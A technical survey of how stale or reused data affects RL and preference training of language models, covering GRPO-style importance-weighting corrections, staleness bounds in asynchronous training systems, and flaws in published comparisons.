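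Training on a correct preference label can also make the model worse if both answers are worse than what it writes now. For example, raising the probability of the better of two poor summaries pulls the model back toward poor summaries. The test that compares current answers with stored ones can help detect this risk, but a win for the current answers doesn't prove that training on the stored pairs is harmful. After a round of training on fresh pairs, Llama-3's answers won 69% of comparisons with the stored answers, yet a round on the stored pairs still raised its win rate by 2.3 points.

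#### Fresh answers with an unreliable judge

Fresh pairs can do more damage than old ones when the judge is wrong. Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison after flipping some of the original labels at random. With 30% of the labels flipped, iterated DPO still beat offline DPO, 54.4% to 49.1%. With 45% flipped, offline DPO fell to 37.6%, while iterated DPO fell to 19.3% after the first round, 12.8% after the second and 11.3% after the third.

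Offline DPO still worked from labels of which slightly more than half were correct. In the iterated run, the faulty preference model picked the best and worst of eight new answers, so its errors had many chances to affect the choice. Each round then trained the model to write more answers like those the preference model scored highly. This resembles the collapse under majority voting, where new labels also stopped helping once they no longer correlated with correctness.

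A reward model trained only on early answers is likely to make systematic mistakes on later ones, for instance by rewarding a style that used to go with good answers. Such mistakes could do harm at a lower error rate than random flips, since they all push in the same direction. None of these preference studies measured how the reward model's accuracy changed as the model being trained moved away from the answers used to train the reward model.

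One way to keep the judge current is to give it regular feedback from a better judge. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 learns to write plans for alignment research experiments, and another copy of the same model judges them. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 stands in for a human expert and gives the judge written feedback. The researchers compare this with training directly on the expert's scores, which would be impractical with real experts, and with using the judge without feedback. They also count how many plans the expert has to assess, because that number determines whether it would be practical for a developer to update the judge throughout a run.

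## Experiments that age reinforcement learning data on purpose

A language model can learn from its own answers even when they are hundreds of updates old, if the algorithm limits the harm that a small share of them cause. Researchers have tested this by deliberately delaying or reusing data during reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics problems. A program checks each answer against a known solution, so the reward for an old answer stays correct. But an old answer still comes from an earlier version of the model, and the score that the algorithm computes from the reward goes out of date.

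### How GRPO scores an answer

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to each question, often eight, and a program gives each answer a reward R. The score, or advantage, of an answer is

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in the answer gets this score. The algorithm also computes the ratio ρ between the current model's probability for the token and the snapshot's. Training then maximises the average over all tokens of

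min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the two limits with the nearest limit. With the usual ε of 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. A token from an answer with a positive score stops contributing to the update once it is more than 1.2 times as likely as it was under the snapshot, and a token from an answer with a negative score stops once it is less than 0.8 times as likely.

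An answer's score depends on how well the model did on the question when it wrote that group of answers. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct answer scores 1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. If the model later gets seven of eight right, a correct answer scores 0.38 and a wrong one −2.65. Training on the old group's scores would then reinforce correct answers 4.6 times too strongly and discourage wrong ones 4.6 times too weakly.

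With graded rewards, the old score can have the wrong sign. Suppose the model writes a program that passes six of ten tests and gets a reward of 0.6. If the group's average was 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the program scores 1, and training makes it more likely. Once the model's average reaches 0.8, with the same standard deviation, the same program should score −1.

The probability ratio doesn't fix this, because it changes how much an old answer counts but leaves the old mean and standard deviation in place. Without clipping, errors in the mean cancel out over a large enough batch, but errors in the standard deviation do not. In the example with eight answers, the scores of a correct and a wrong answer are 2.31 apart in the old group and 3.02 apart in the new one, so the old scores give the question about three-quarters of its proper weight. With clipping, errors in the mean don't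 cancel out either, because the sign of the score determines which limit applies.

The experiments compare old data with new data as a whole, so they don't show how much of the harm comes from old scores and how much from old answers.

### Ways to weight an old answer

An exact correction would multiply each answer's update by the product of its token ratios, but in long answers this product varies far too much. GRPO weights each token by its own ratio instead. GSPO, another common algorithm, gives the whole answer one weight, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

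(ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_T)^(1/T)

If every token has become 1% more likely, this weight is 1.01 for an answer of any length. The exact weight keeps growing with length. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, criticise GSPO for this bias and return to the full product W, but pass it through a function that shrinks extreme values:

Wᵃ e^(b(1 − W))

Answers with positive scores use an a of 2 and a b of 3, and answers with negative scores use the reverse. An answer with a W of 1 keeps a weight of 1. A good answer with a W of 2 gets a weight of 0.20, and a bad answer with a W of 0.1 gets 0.006, so training almost stops suppressing a bad answer that the model already rarely writes. W is often tiny for long answers, and the function can then remove old answers almost entirely, including good ones.

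**Truncation** caps the ratio but keeps the token in the update. If a token from a good answer has a ratio of 5, ordinary clipping drops it from the update, while truncated importance sampling with a cap of 2 gives it a weight of 2. CISPO also caps token ratios. TOPR works on whole answers, giving every good answer a weight of 1 and capping the weight of bad answers at 1.

**Masking** removes tokens or answers that have drifted too far. *Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) introduces M2PO, which squares the logarithm of each token's ratio and averages the result over the batch. If the average is above 0.04, M2PO drops the most extreme tokens until the average is low enough. Suppose 98 tokens have a ratio of 1 and two tokens from good answers have a ratio of 5. The average is 0.052, so M2PO drops one of the two, whereas ordinary clipping would drop both.

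Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, filter old tokens so that the ones they keep match what the current model would produce. They accept each token with probability ρ/M, where ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the snapshot that generated it, and M is the highest such ratio for any possible next token. Suppose the snapshot chose A and B equally often, while the current model chooses A 80% of the time. A has a ratio of 1.6 and B has a ratio of 0.4, so they accept every A and a quarter of the Bs. From 100 old tokens, they keep about 50 As and 12 Bs, which matches the current model's 80/20 mixture.

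Accepted tokens get a weight of 1, and rejected tokens keep their ratio as their weight. Li and colleagues state that this leaves the expected update unchanged, but it doesn't in this example. The rejected Bs still count at 0.4 each, so the As total 50 and the Bs total 27.5, a mixture of about 65 to 35. The filter corrects only part of the difference between the old model and the new one, though it makes the weights less variable.

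*Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) describes a method called self-anchored normalisation (SAN), which needs no record of the snapshot's probabilities. SAN calculates each token's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability under the current model, and reduces the weight of any token whose surprisal is above the average for the same answer. A token with four times the average surprisal has its weight cut to a quarter.

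In *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a training goal that stays fixed as the model changes. They train diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. The goal is the optimum of RL with a KL penalty, which depends only on the pretrained model, the rewards and the strength of the penalty. An old answer's weight then depends on its reward and on how likely the pretrained model and the snapshot were to write it, none of which change while the model trains on the batch.

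### What clipping throws away

Zheng and colleagues stored each batch of answers for a set number of updates and then trained on it once, so their results don't mix the effects of age and repetition. Until the first stored batch was old enough, they used new answers from the base model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using ordinary GRPO with delays of 0, 32, 64, 128 and 256 updates. With longer delays, the model learned more slowly and reached a lower accuracy. Its average accuracy across eight mathematics benchmarks fell from 49.3% with nearly fresh answers to 45.7% with a delay of 256. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base fell further, from 50.7% to 40.1%.

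They then removed clipping. The model at first did better than the one trained with clipping on equally old answers, and sometimes matched one trained on fresh answers, but it later collapsed. The old answers evidently contained useful information that clipping had discarded.

When a 32-billion-parameter model was trained on answers with the longest delay, clipping removed 1.22% of tokens, compared with 0.05% when the answers were nearly fresh. Though few, the removed tokens are important because they tend to come where the model spreads probability over several possible next tokens. The most frequent include words that often begin a step of reasoning, such as "First", "Thus" and "verify".

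If the snapshot gave a token a 2% chance, its probability ratio reaches the upper limit of 1.2 when its probability rises to 2.4%. A token with a 90% chance can never reach that limit, because its ratio can't exceed 1.11. Clipping therefore prevents the model from making a rare but useful choice much more common, but still lets it become more certain of what it already does.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *BAPO*, found the same bias when they measured entropy, which is how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A model with low entropy tries few new approaches, so RL has fewer to choose from. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO on data of different ages. With older data, entropy fell faster, more tokens hit the clipping limits and training became less stable. Wrong answers also dominated the updates, partly because the model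 wrote longer answers to hard questions.

Raising the upper limit improved accuracy and counteracted the fall in entropy. Loosening the lower limit, which lets in more rare tokens from bad answers, reduced accuracy and made entropy collapse sooner. BAPO therefore adjusts both limits at every update, starting from 0.6 and 1.2 and raising them until good answers supply at least 40% of the training signal. On two sets of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.7% with BAPO and 64.2% with GRPO.

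M2PO recovers most of what clipping loses. With answers at least 256 updates old, it removed only 0.06% of tokens in the 32-billion-parameter model and beat GRPO trained on nearly fresh answers on five of six models. That comparison changes the algorithm as well as the age of the data, so it doesn't show that old answers are as good as new ones. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), M2PO averaged 58.5% on Qwen3-8B-Base with nearly fresh answers and 56.9% with older ones, so staleness still lowered its score slightly.

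### Why loose clipping leads to collapse

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B generate a large set of answers, then trained it on them for 1,024 updates before generating the next set. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the model stopped improving early. With limits of 0 and 5, it learned well at first and then collapsed. They traced the collapse to particular tokens.

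Before the collapse, tokens from bad answers had become far less likely than they were under the snapshot. This happens because the stored answers keep supplying the same kinds of mistake, and each update suppresses them further. Tian and colleagues looked for bad answers containing a token whose ratio had fallen below 0.0001. They tried removing different parts of these answers from training:

- Removing only the tokens with very low ratios did not prevent the collapse.
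- Removing the other tokens after the first very low ratio kept training stable.
- Removing the whole answer also kept training stable.

The harm came mainly from the text after the tokens that had become very unlikely. Those tokens did little harm themselves, because their low ratios made their updates tiny. Suppose the current model is 100,000 times less likely than the snapshot to begin a solution with a certain wrong assumption. Given that beginning, it might still continue in much the same way as the snapshot, so the later tokens would have ratios near 1. GRPO would then suppress them at almost full strength, even though the current model hardly ever begins that way. The theory predicts this error for token-level weights, because they leave out how likely the current model is to have written the preceding text.

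Tian and colleagues' method, μ-GRPO, keeps the loose limits and drops an entire bad answer once any of its tokens has a ratio below 0.0001. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* addresses the same error by including the preceding text in the weight, and its method scored 1.4 points higher on average than M2PO on the older answers.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training runs of 4,096 updates. Each heading gives the number of updates per set of answers.

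| Model | GRPO, 4 | GRPO, 1,024 | M2PO, 1,024 | μ-GRPO, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6% | 18.3% | 21.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 46.8% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 29.5% | 25.5% | 28.1% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.3% | 41.2% | 50.1% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 67.8% | 68.6% |

Ordinary GRPO lost between 4.0 and 9.1 points when it used each set for 1,024 updates. μ-GRPO recovered all of this loss on four models and most of it on Qwen3-8B-Base, where M2PO did better. Training on such old data is faster because the computers switch less often between generating answers and training. On average, μ-GRPO runs finished 1.53 times as fast as standard GRPO runs. For Qwen3-8B-Base, training time fell from 58.2 hours to 25.9, with accuracy 2.1 points lower.

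### How much accuracy staleness costs

Even with a correction, a model eventually needs new answers to train on. Tian and colleagues kept the number of updates at 4,096 and varied how many times Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated a set of answers. Average accuracy was 47.3% with eight sets, 48.0% with four, 46.1% with two and 45.7% with a single set from the starting model. Standard GRPO, which generated 1,024 sets, also reached 47.3%. Never refreshing the data therefore lowered accuracy by 1.6 points compared with either eight or 1,024 sets. These differences are small and vary across benchmarks. On the 2023 AMC competition problems, the model that never refreshed its data scored highest of the four.

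Another experiment used a single set of generated answers and varied only the batch size. Small batches gave 1,259 updates and an accuracy of 44.2%, while large ones gave 157 updates and 41.9%. The extra updates helped accuracy more than the added staleness hurt it, so a developer who can generate only one set of answers should probably train on it for longer.

Shen and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. They split each batch of answers into 4 to 64 parts and made one update on each, so the later parts were older when the model trained on them. SAPO, one of the methods they compared, reduces extreme token ratios gradually instead of cutting them off.

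| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | SAPO | VESPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.0% | 59.9% | 65.2% | 70.0% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 59.1% | 51.7% | 70.0% |
| 16 | 51.1% | 58.3% | 50.5% | 67.3% |
| 32 | 52.4% | 50.0% | 20.9% | 64.5% |
| 64 | 48.6% | 47.6% | 16.5% | 61.8% |

VESPO was the most accurate method at every level of staleness, but its accuracy fell by 8.2 points between 4 and 64 updates, compared with 5.4 for GRPO. Shen and colleagues emphasise that VESPO's training rewards followed nearly the same curve at every level, so a stable reward can hide a loss of accuracy on test questions. VESPO's lead over GRPO was larger at 4 updates than at 64, so most of it can't be due to better handling of long delays. The lead may come partly from differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model, which Shen and colleagues consider especially disruptive in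 mixture-of-experts models. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, VESPO's lead over GRPO was only 1.5 points.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen3-8B-Base. When they raised the number of updates per batch from 4 to 8 and then 16, accuracy fell with or without their token filter, but each algorithm was more accurate with the filter at every level. Their other results suggest that the exact form of the ratio matters less when the data is fairly fresh. In their main comparison, GRPO averaged 49.1%, and removing the ratio lowered this only to 47.3%. Adding the filter raised it to 52.6%.

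### Why the studies disagree about tolerable staleness

The published figures for staleness measure different things. Zheng and colleagues' figure of 256 is the minimum age of the stored answers. Tian and colleagues' figure of 1,024 is the number of updates between data sets, so the answers start fresh and are about 512 updates old on average. Shen and colleagues' figure of 64 corresponds to an average age of about 32 updates.

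| Study | What the largest figure counts | Age of the answers, in updates |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Delay of 256 before an answer's only use | 256–259 |
| Tian and colleagues, main comparison | 1,024 updates on each data set | 0–1,023 |
| Shen and colleagues | 64 updates on each batch | 0–63 |
| Li and colleagues | 16 updates on each batch | 0–15 |
| Pan | 96 updates between refreshes of the model that writes the answers | 0–95 |

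Measuring the age of data in updates also doesn't show how far the model has moved, since this depends on the learning rate. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two small Llama models on mathematics with GRPO and no extra correction. They refreshed the model that writes the answers every 8, 16 or 32 updates and tried four learning rates. The product of the refresh interval and the learning rate predicted which runs would collapse. Every run with a product of 0.0000016 or less stayed stable, and every run in the main sweep at 0.0000032 or more collapsed. A developer who doubles the refresh interval would have to halve the learning rate to keep the product the same.

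The time of collapse depended only on the learning rate. Whatever the refresh interval, the Llama runs that collapsed did so after 32 updates at a learning rate of 0.000001 and after 320 at a tenth of that rate. These times are approximate, because Song and colleagues dated each collapse by the refreshed model that first showed it, and most settings had only one run. Even so, they show that a short experiment can end too early to detect a collapse. With a refresh every 16 updates and a learning rate of 0.0000002, the reward held up until update 160, so this setting would have looked safe in a study that stopped at update 100.

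The numerical limit doesn't carry over to other experiments. Pan trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on school mathematics with a refresh every 64 updates and a learning rate of 0.000002. The product of the refresh interval and the learning rate is 40 times the value at which the Llama models collapsed, yet GRPO without a correction reached between 74% and 78% accuracy after 100 updates. In a run of 300 updates, accuracy peaked at 82% and ended at 72%. The model, the task and the length of the run all seem to affect how much staleness training can tolerate. Song and colleagues recommend that developers find the limit for their own setup with a few trial runs, then check the chosen settings in a full-length run.

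#### Baselines that were not what they seemed

Mistakes in a comparison can produce larger differences than the methods themselves. Pan at first found that SAN was much better than its competitors on stale data. One competitor, which was supposed to use clipping, fell to between 10% and 28% accuracy with a refresh every 96 updates. But the training software had calculated the old probabilities with the current model at the start of each update, instead of using those the snapshot had recorded. The model made only one update on each batch, so every ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect.

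Truncated importance sampling, which did use the recorded probabilities, ended at 76–79% under the same conditions, about level with a variant of SAN at 75–77%. The large gap between the corrected and uncorrected runs is good evidence that a simple ceiling on the ratio can prevent this kind of collapse. However, the runs lasted only 100 updates, so they included just one data refresh, near the end.

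In a second training program, Pan simulated delay by storing batches in a queue. While the queue filled up, the program trained on the same 48 answers for 33 updates in a row, and truncated importance sampling ended with an average reward of zero in all four runs. After a fix made every update use a different batch of the same age, the average reward was 0.70. The program's log of data age looked correct in both cases, so the failure could easily have been mistaken for evidence that truncation doesn't work on old data. SAN did about equally well with and without the fix, and after it still scored 7 to 10 points higher than truncation on test questions.

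Pan's results may help explain why the same method can look good in one study and bad in another. CISPO scored 54.4% to GRPO's 49.1% in Li and colleagues' comparison, but 48.7% to GRPO's 57.0% in Shen and colleagues'. The two studies used different models and training settings, so both results could be right.

The choice of which version of a model to report also affects the results. Zheng, Tian, Shen and their colleagues all tested models repeatedly during training and reported the version with the best average score. This is reasonable for a developer who saves many versions and has a good test for choosing among them. But the best score doesn't reflect a later collapse, so two methods with similar scores may differ greatly in how safely a developer could leave them running.

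## Logs and trials from large asynchronous training systems

Large training systems use old answers because waiting for fresh ones would leave much of their hardware idle. An answer's age is counted here in versions, which are sets of weights that the training machines send to the machines writing the answers. In published trials, models trained on answers up to three versions old did about as well as models trained on fresh ones. One system collapsed with a limit of ten versions, but another worked with a limit of 32. A version can include several updates, so these limits aren't directly comparable with the ages in the deliberate experiments.

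### Why large systems accept old answers

In synchronous training, the model writes a full batch of answers, and the update begins only when the last one is finished. A few answers take much longer than the rest. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a synchronous run in which, at step 100, the longest answer had 30,720 tokens and the average answer had 3,536. If each answer keeps its own slot on a machine until the whole batch is done, the slots are empty 88% of the time.

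An asynchronous system generates answers on some machines while it trains the model on others. Each update starts as soon as enough answers are ready, and answers that take longer go into a later batch. This matters most for agent tasks, which vary greatly in length. Z.ai trained *GLM-5* (2026) on reasoning problems using only answers from the current model, but switched to asynchronous training for agent tasks.

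New weights often arrive when the model is halfway through an answer. Many systems load them and continue the same answer, which then spans several versions of the model. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) trained a 106-billion-parameter model this way. Each training step took about 25 minutes, and more than twice as long if the weights could not change during an answer. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the same technique made training up to four times faster without hurting accuracy. Apple's system, *RLAX* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), throws away unfinished answers when new weights arrive. DORA, which the Chinese company Meituan uses, keeps some machines on the old version until they finish their answers.

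Hu and colleagues prefer to have a single model write each answer because the usual RL algorithms assume this. But the end of a long answer is less out of date if newer weights generate it, and they accept that neither approach is better in every respect.

### How an answer becomes three versions old

A staleness bound is the largest gap a system allows between the model version that began an answer and the version that trains on it. If the trainer produces a new version every 20 minutes and the model needs 45 minutes to write a long answer, the version that began the answer will be at least two versions old when the answer is finished.

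| Minute | Training machines | The answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Send out version 10 | Version 10 begins writing |
| 20 | Send out version 11 | Version 11 takes over |
| 40 | Send out version 12 | Version 12 takes over |
| 45 | Still computing version 13 | The finished answer joins the queue |
| 60 | Send out version 13 and start the next update | The answer enters the training batch |

Version 13 trains on an answer that version 10 began. Measured by its oldest token, as in *KnitTrans* (2026), the answer is three versions old, so the bound must be at least 3 to allow it. If the model writes at a steady speed, the average token is only 2.3 versions old.

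A system can enforce a bound simply by limiting how many answers are in progress or waiting. With a bound of 3, it starts no new answers once it has four batches' worth. The system in *STALEFLOW* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tracks each answer separately. It reserves a place for the answer in the last batch that the bound allows, then moves the answer to the earliest free place when it is finished.

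The bound is only a maximum. StaleFlow uses the full allowance to gain speed, and with a bound of 3, most of its batches eventually contained only answers three versions old. In DORA's logs, also from runs with a bound of 3, the average age was about one version.

### Trials of different bounds

Li, Lin and colleagues trained three Qwen models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics. Synchronous training and asynchronous training with staleness bounds of 1 and 3 gave similar rewards and test scores. Training collapsed with a bound of 10 or no bound. The asynchronous system, StaleFlow, processed 1.9 times as many tokens per second as the synchronous system on average, so a bound of 3 looks like a good choice.

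The safe limit could be anywhere between 3 and 10. In a separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, larger bounds generally slowed learning. Removing the bound from StaleFlow also changed when its machines loaded new weights, so that comparison didn't isolate the bound's effect.

RLAX has separate settings for how often the writing machines load new weights and how old an answer the trainer accepts. The usual values are 16 and 32, so the machines load every sixteenth version. (RLAX counts a fresh answer as 1, so its 32 corresponds to 31 in StaleFlow.) Zhou, Zhang and colleagues trained QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on competitive programming problems with acceptance limits of 16 and 32. The reward rose by about the same amount per step with both limits, but the average step took 75 seconds with a limit of 16 and 45 seconds with a limit of 32.

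Going from 16 to 32 did little harm, but this comparison had no run on fresh answers, so it can't show whether 16 was already harmful. In another test, with a 3-billion-parameter model and only ten training samples, high staleness slowed learning and delayed the point where the reward levelled off. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tolerable amount of staleness depends on the workload, and advise trial runs before a full experiment.

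Nobody has tested why a limit of 32 worked in RLAX when 10 failed in StaleFlow. The weights may have changed less with each version in RLAX. In experiments by Song and colleagues, the learning rate mattered as much as the refresh interval. The algorithm also matters, as Senghaas and colleagues found when GSPO collapsed with a delay of eight steps and CISPO did not.

#### Recomputing the old probabilities

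RLAX also differs in that it recomputes the probabilities it uses to reweight old answers. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model add numbers in different orders, so their rounding differs. RLAX reduces this mismatch by running a copy of the old model in the same layout as the trainer, so the ratio between old and new probabilities mostly reflects real changes in the model.

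Zhou, Zhang and colleagues compared 512-step runs with and without this recomputation. At each training step, they measured the average gap between the old and current models' log-probabilities. The 95th percentile of these averages was 0.044 without recomputing and 0.020 with it, which correspond to errors of roughly 4.5% and 2% in a token's probability. Without recomputing, the gap also spiked sharply when rewards were unstable. Recomputing slowed the whole system by less than 10%.

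A system that updates the model's weights while it is writing an answer would have to keep every version of the model that wrote part of that answer. GLM-5's developers considered this impractical and instead used the probabilities recorded when the model wrote the answer.

### Where the delay builds up

In the timeline, the answer aged by two versions while the model wrote it and by one in the queue. *Stale but Stable* (2026) divided staleness into these two parts. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) later measured both in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with several limits on how old an answer could be. Larger limits slowed early learning, most clearly at a limit of 8.

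In the run with a limit of 8, the model wrote answers faster than the trainer could use them, so the queue grew and answers waited longer. The age they gained while being written stayed fairly steady. A longer queue doesn't speed up a trainer that is already busy. If the trainer uses the answers to 12 questions per update and the answers to 60 are already queued, new answers wait about five updates.

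The PACE method therefore discards surplus answers. If the queue holds 150 answers and the target is 100, it aims to discard a third. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 41.3% with PACE, 36.3% with the same asynchronous system without filtering, and 41.1% with synchronous training. In a timing test, a step took 28 seconds with PACE and 97 seconds with synchronous training. The accuracy figures come from each run's best checkpoint in the first 300 steps, so a later collapse might not show in them.

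Discarding old answers can also bias the training data toward easier questions. When a version of PACE simply discarded the oldest answers, training reward rose above that of synchronous training, but test accuracy was only 39.2%. Hard questions take longer to answer, so the filter had probably made the training data easier. The full method gives less weight to the age an answer gains while it is being written if the updated model still assigns similar probabilities to the part already written. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) warns of the same bias in systems that drop answers for taking too long.

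The training algorithm can add to the delay. With GRPO, the first answer to finish in a group of eight has to wait for the other seven. *Li²SAO* (2026) reduced staleness by switching to one answer per question during the run. The hardware layout also matters. In *KnitTrans*, a system with separate machines for writing and training had answers about one step older and a lower reward than a system that used the same machines for both tasks, although the staleness controls were the same.

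### Whether old answers are worse

Hu and colleagues used training logs to check whether old answers have lower quality. The logs cover steps 20 to 100 of runs with DORA and two other systems, and contain 22,820 records, each with 16 answers to one question. The main comparison uses 4,093 records from DORA. Fresh answers were correct 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.6% for answers one version old.

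This might suggest that the older model was worse, but Hu and colleagues argue that the questions were harder. Hard questions need longer answers, which are more likely to finish after a new version has arrived. The median length was 1,495 tokens for the older answers and 1,015 for the fresh ones. When Hu and colleagues grouped the records by difficulty, the gap almost vanished:

| Pass rate used to group the records | Fresh answers correct | One-version-old answers correct |
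|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 10.93% (187 records) | 11.27% (667 records) |
| 25–50% | 34.42% (146) | 34.39% (580) |
| 50–75% | 60.67% (184) | 60.05% (625) |
| Above 75% | 86.55% (441) | 86.55% (1,263) |

The overall gap arises because 46% of the fresh records are in the easiest group, compared with 40% of the older ones.

However, the groups appear to be based on the same pass rates that the table compares. If age lowered the success rate on a question from 80% to 70%, the record would move from the top group to the one below, and the averages within the groups would hardly change. A second analysis, of 141,632 answers from another system, has the same problem. In its hardest group, fresh and old answers both scored exactly 6.25%, or one correct answer in sixteen, which is the only score above zero that the group allows.

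Other evidence supports Hu and colleagues' explanation better. The success rate of fresh answers rose by only 0.113 percentage points per step, so using a model one version older should lower it by about 0.1 points, not 3.3. In a test where the model's weights stayed fixed, Li, Ling and colleagues also found that questions with lower accuracy had older answers. Age can't have lowered accuracy there, because the same weights produced every answer. A more direct test would have both versions answer the same questions.

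Old answers may be less useful for training than fresh ones even if they are just as good, because their advantages can still be out of date. In Hu and colleagues' 100-step training runs, the reward stayed close to that of synchronous training with bounds of 1 and 3, but rose somewhat more slowly with 3. Each step included 16 updates, so even an answer one version old came from a model many updates behind.

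### The limits that model developers report

Several technical reports from 2026 describe very tight limits on how old the answers used for training can be. *T1* (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter agent on answers that were always exactly one version old. *Motif 3* (2026) also sets the limit at one update, discards older answers and makes the trainer wait if there aren't enough recent ones.

Other developers allow more. Senghaas and colleagues discard an answer if more than eight versions contributed to it. GLM-5's developers discard an answer if its oldest part exceeds a preset age. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a less wasteful rule, which ignores tokens that are too old and keeps the rest if enough of the answer is fresh. With a limit of two versions, this rule would ignore the first 44% of the answer in the timeline, and the remainder could still be used for training.

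*Limite 1B* (2026) reports training the model for between 7 and 19 updates on the answers from each version, because writing answers was the slowest part of training. The system in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) prepares one batch ahead, but the answers can still be more than one version old.

These reports show that a limit worked for a particular model at full scale, but rarely why it worked. They are still a useful starting point for developers with a similar system. Motif 3's developers combined their limit with weight updates during answers and a cap on probability ratios, so their success can't be attributed to the limit alone. T1's developers had also built a mode with no limit but didn't use it for the large model, so their success with a limit of one version doesn't show that a limit of two would have failed.

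Developers also have little reason to publish the settings that ruined earlier runs, which probably makes old data look safer than it is. Senghaas and colleagues are a partial exception. They report the GSPO collapse and warn that differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can crash a run several days after it starts, too late for a short trial to detect.
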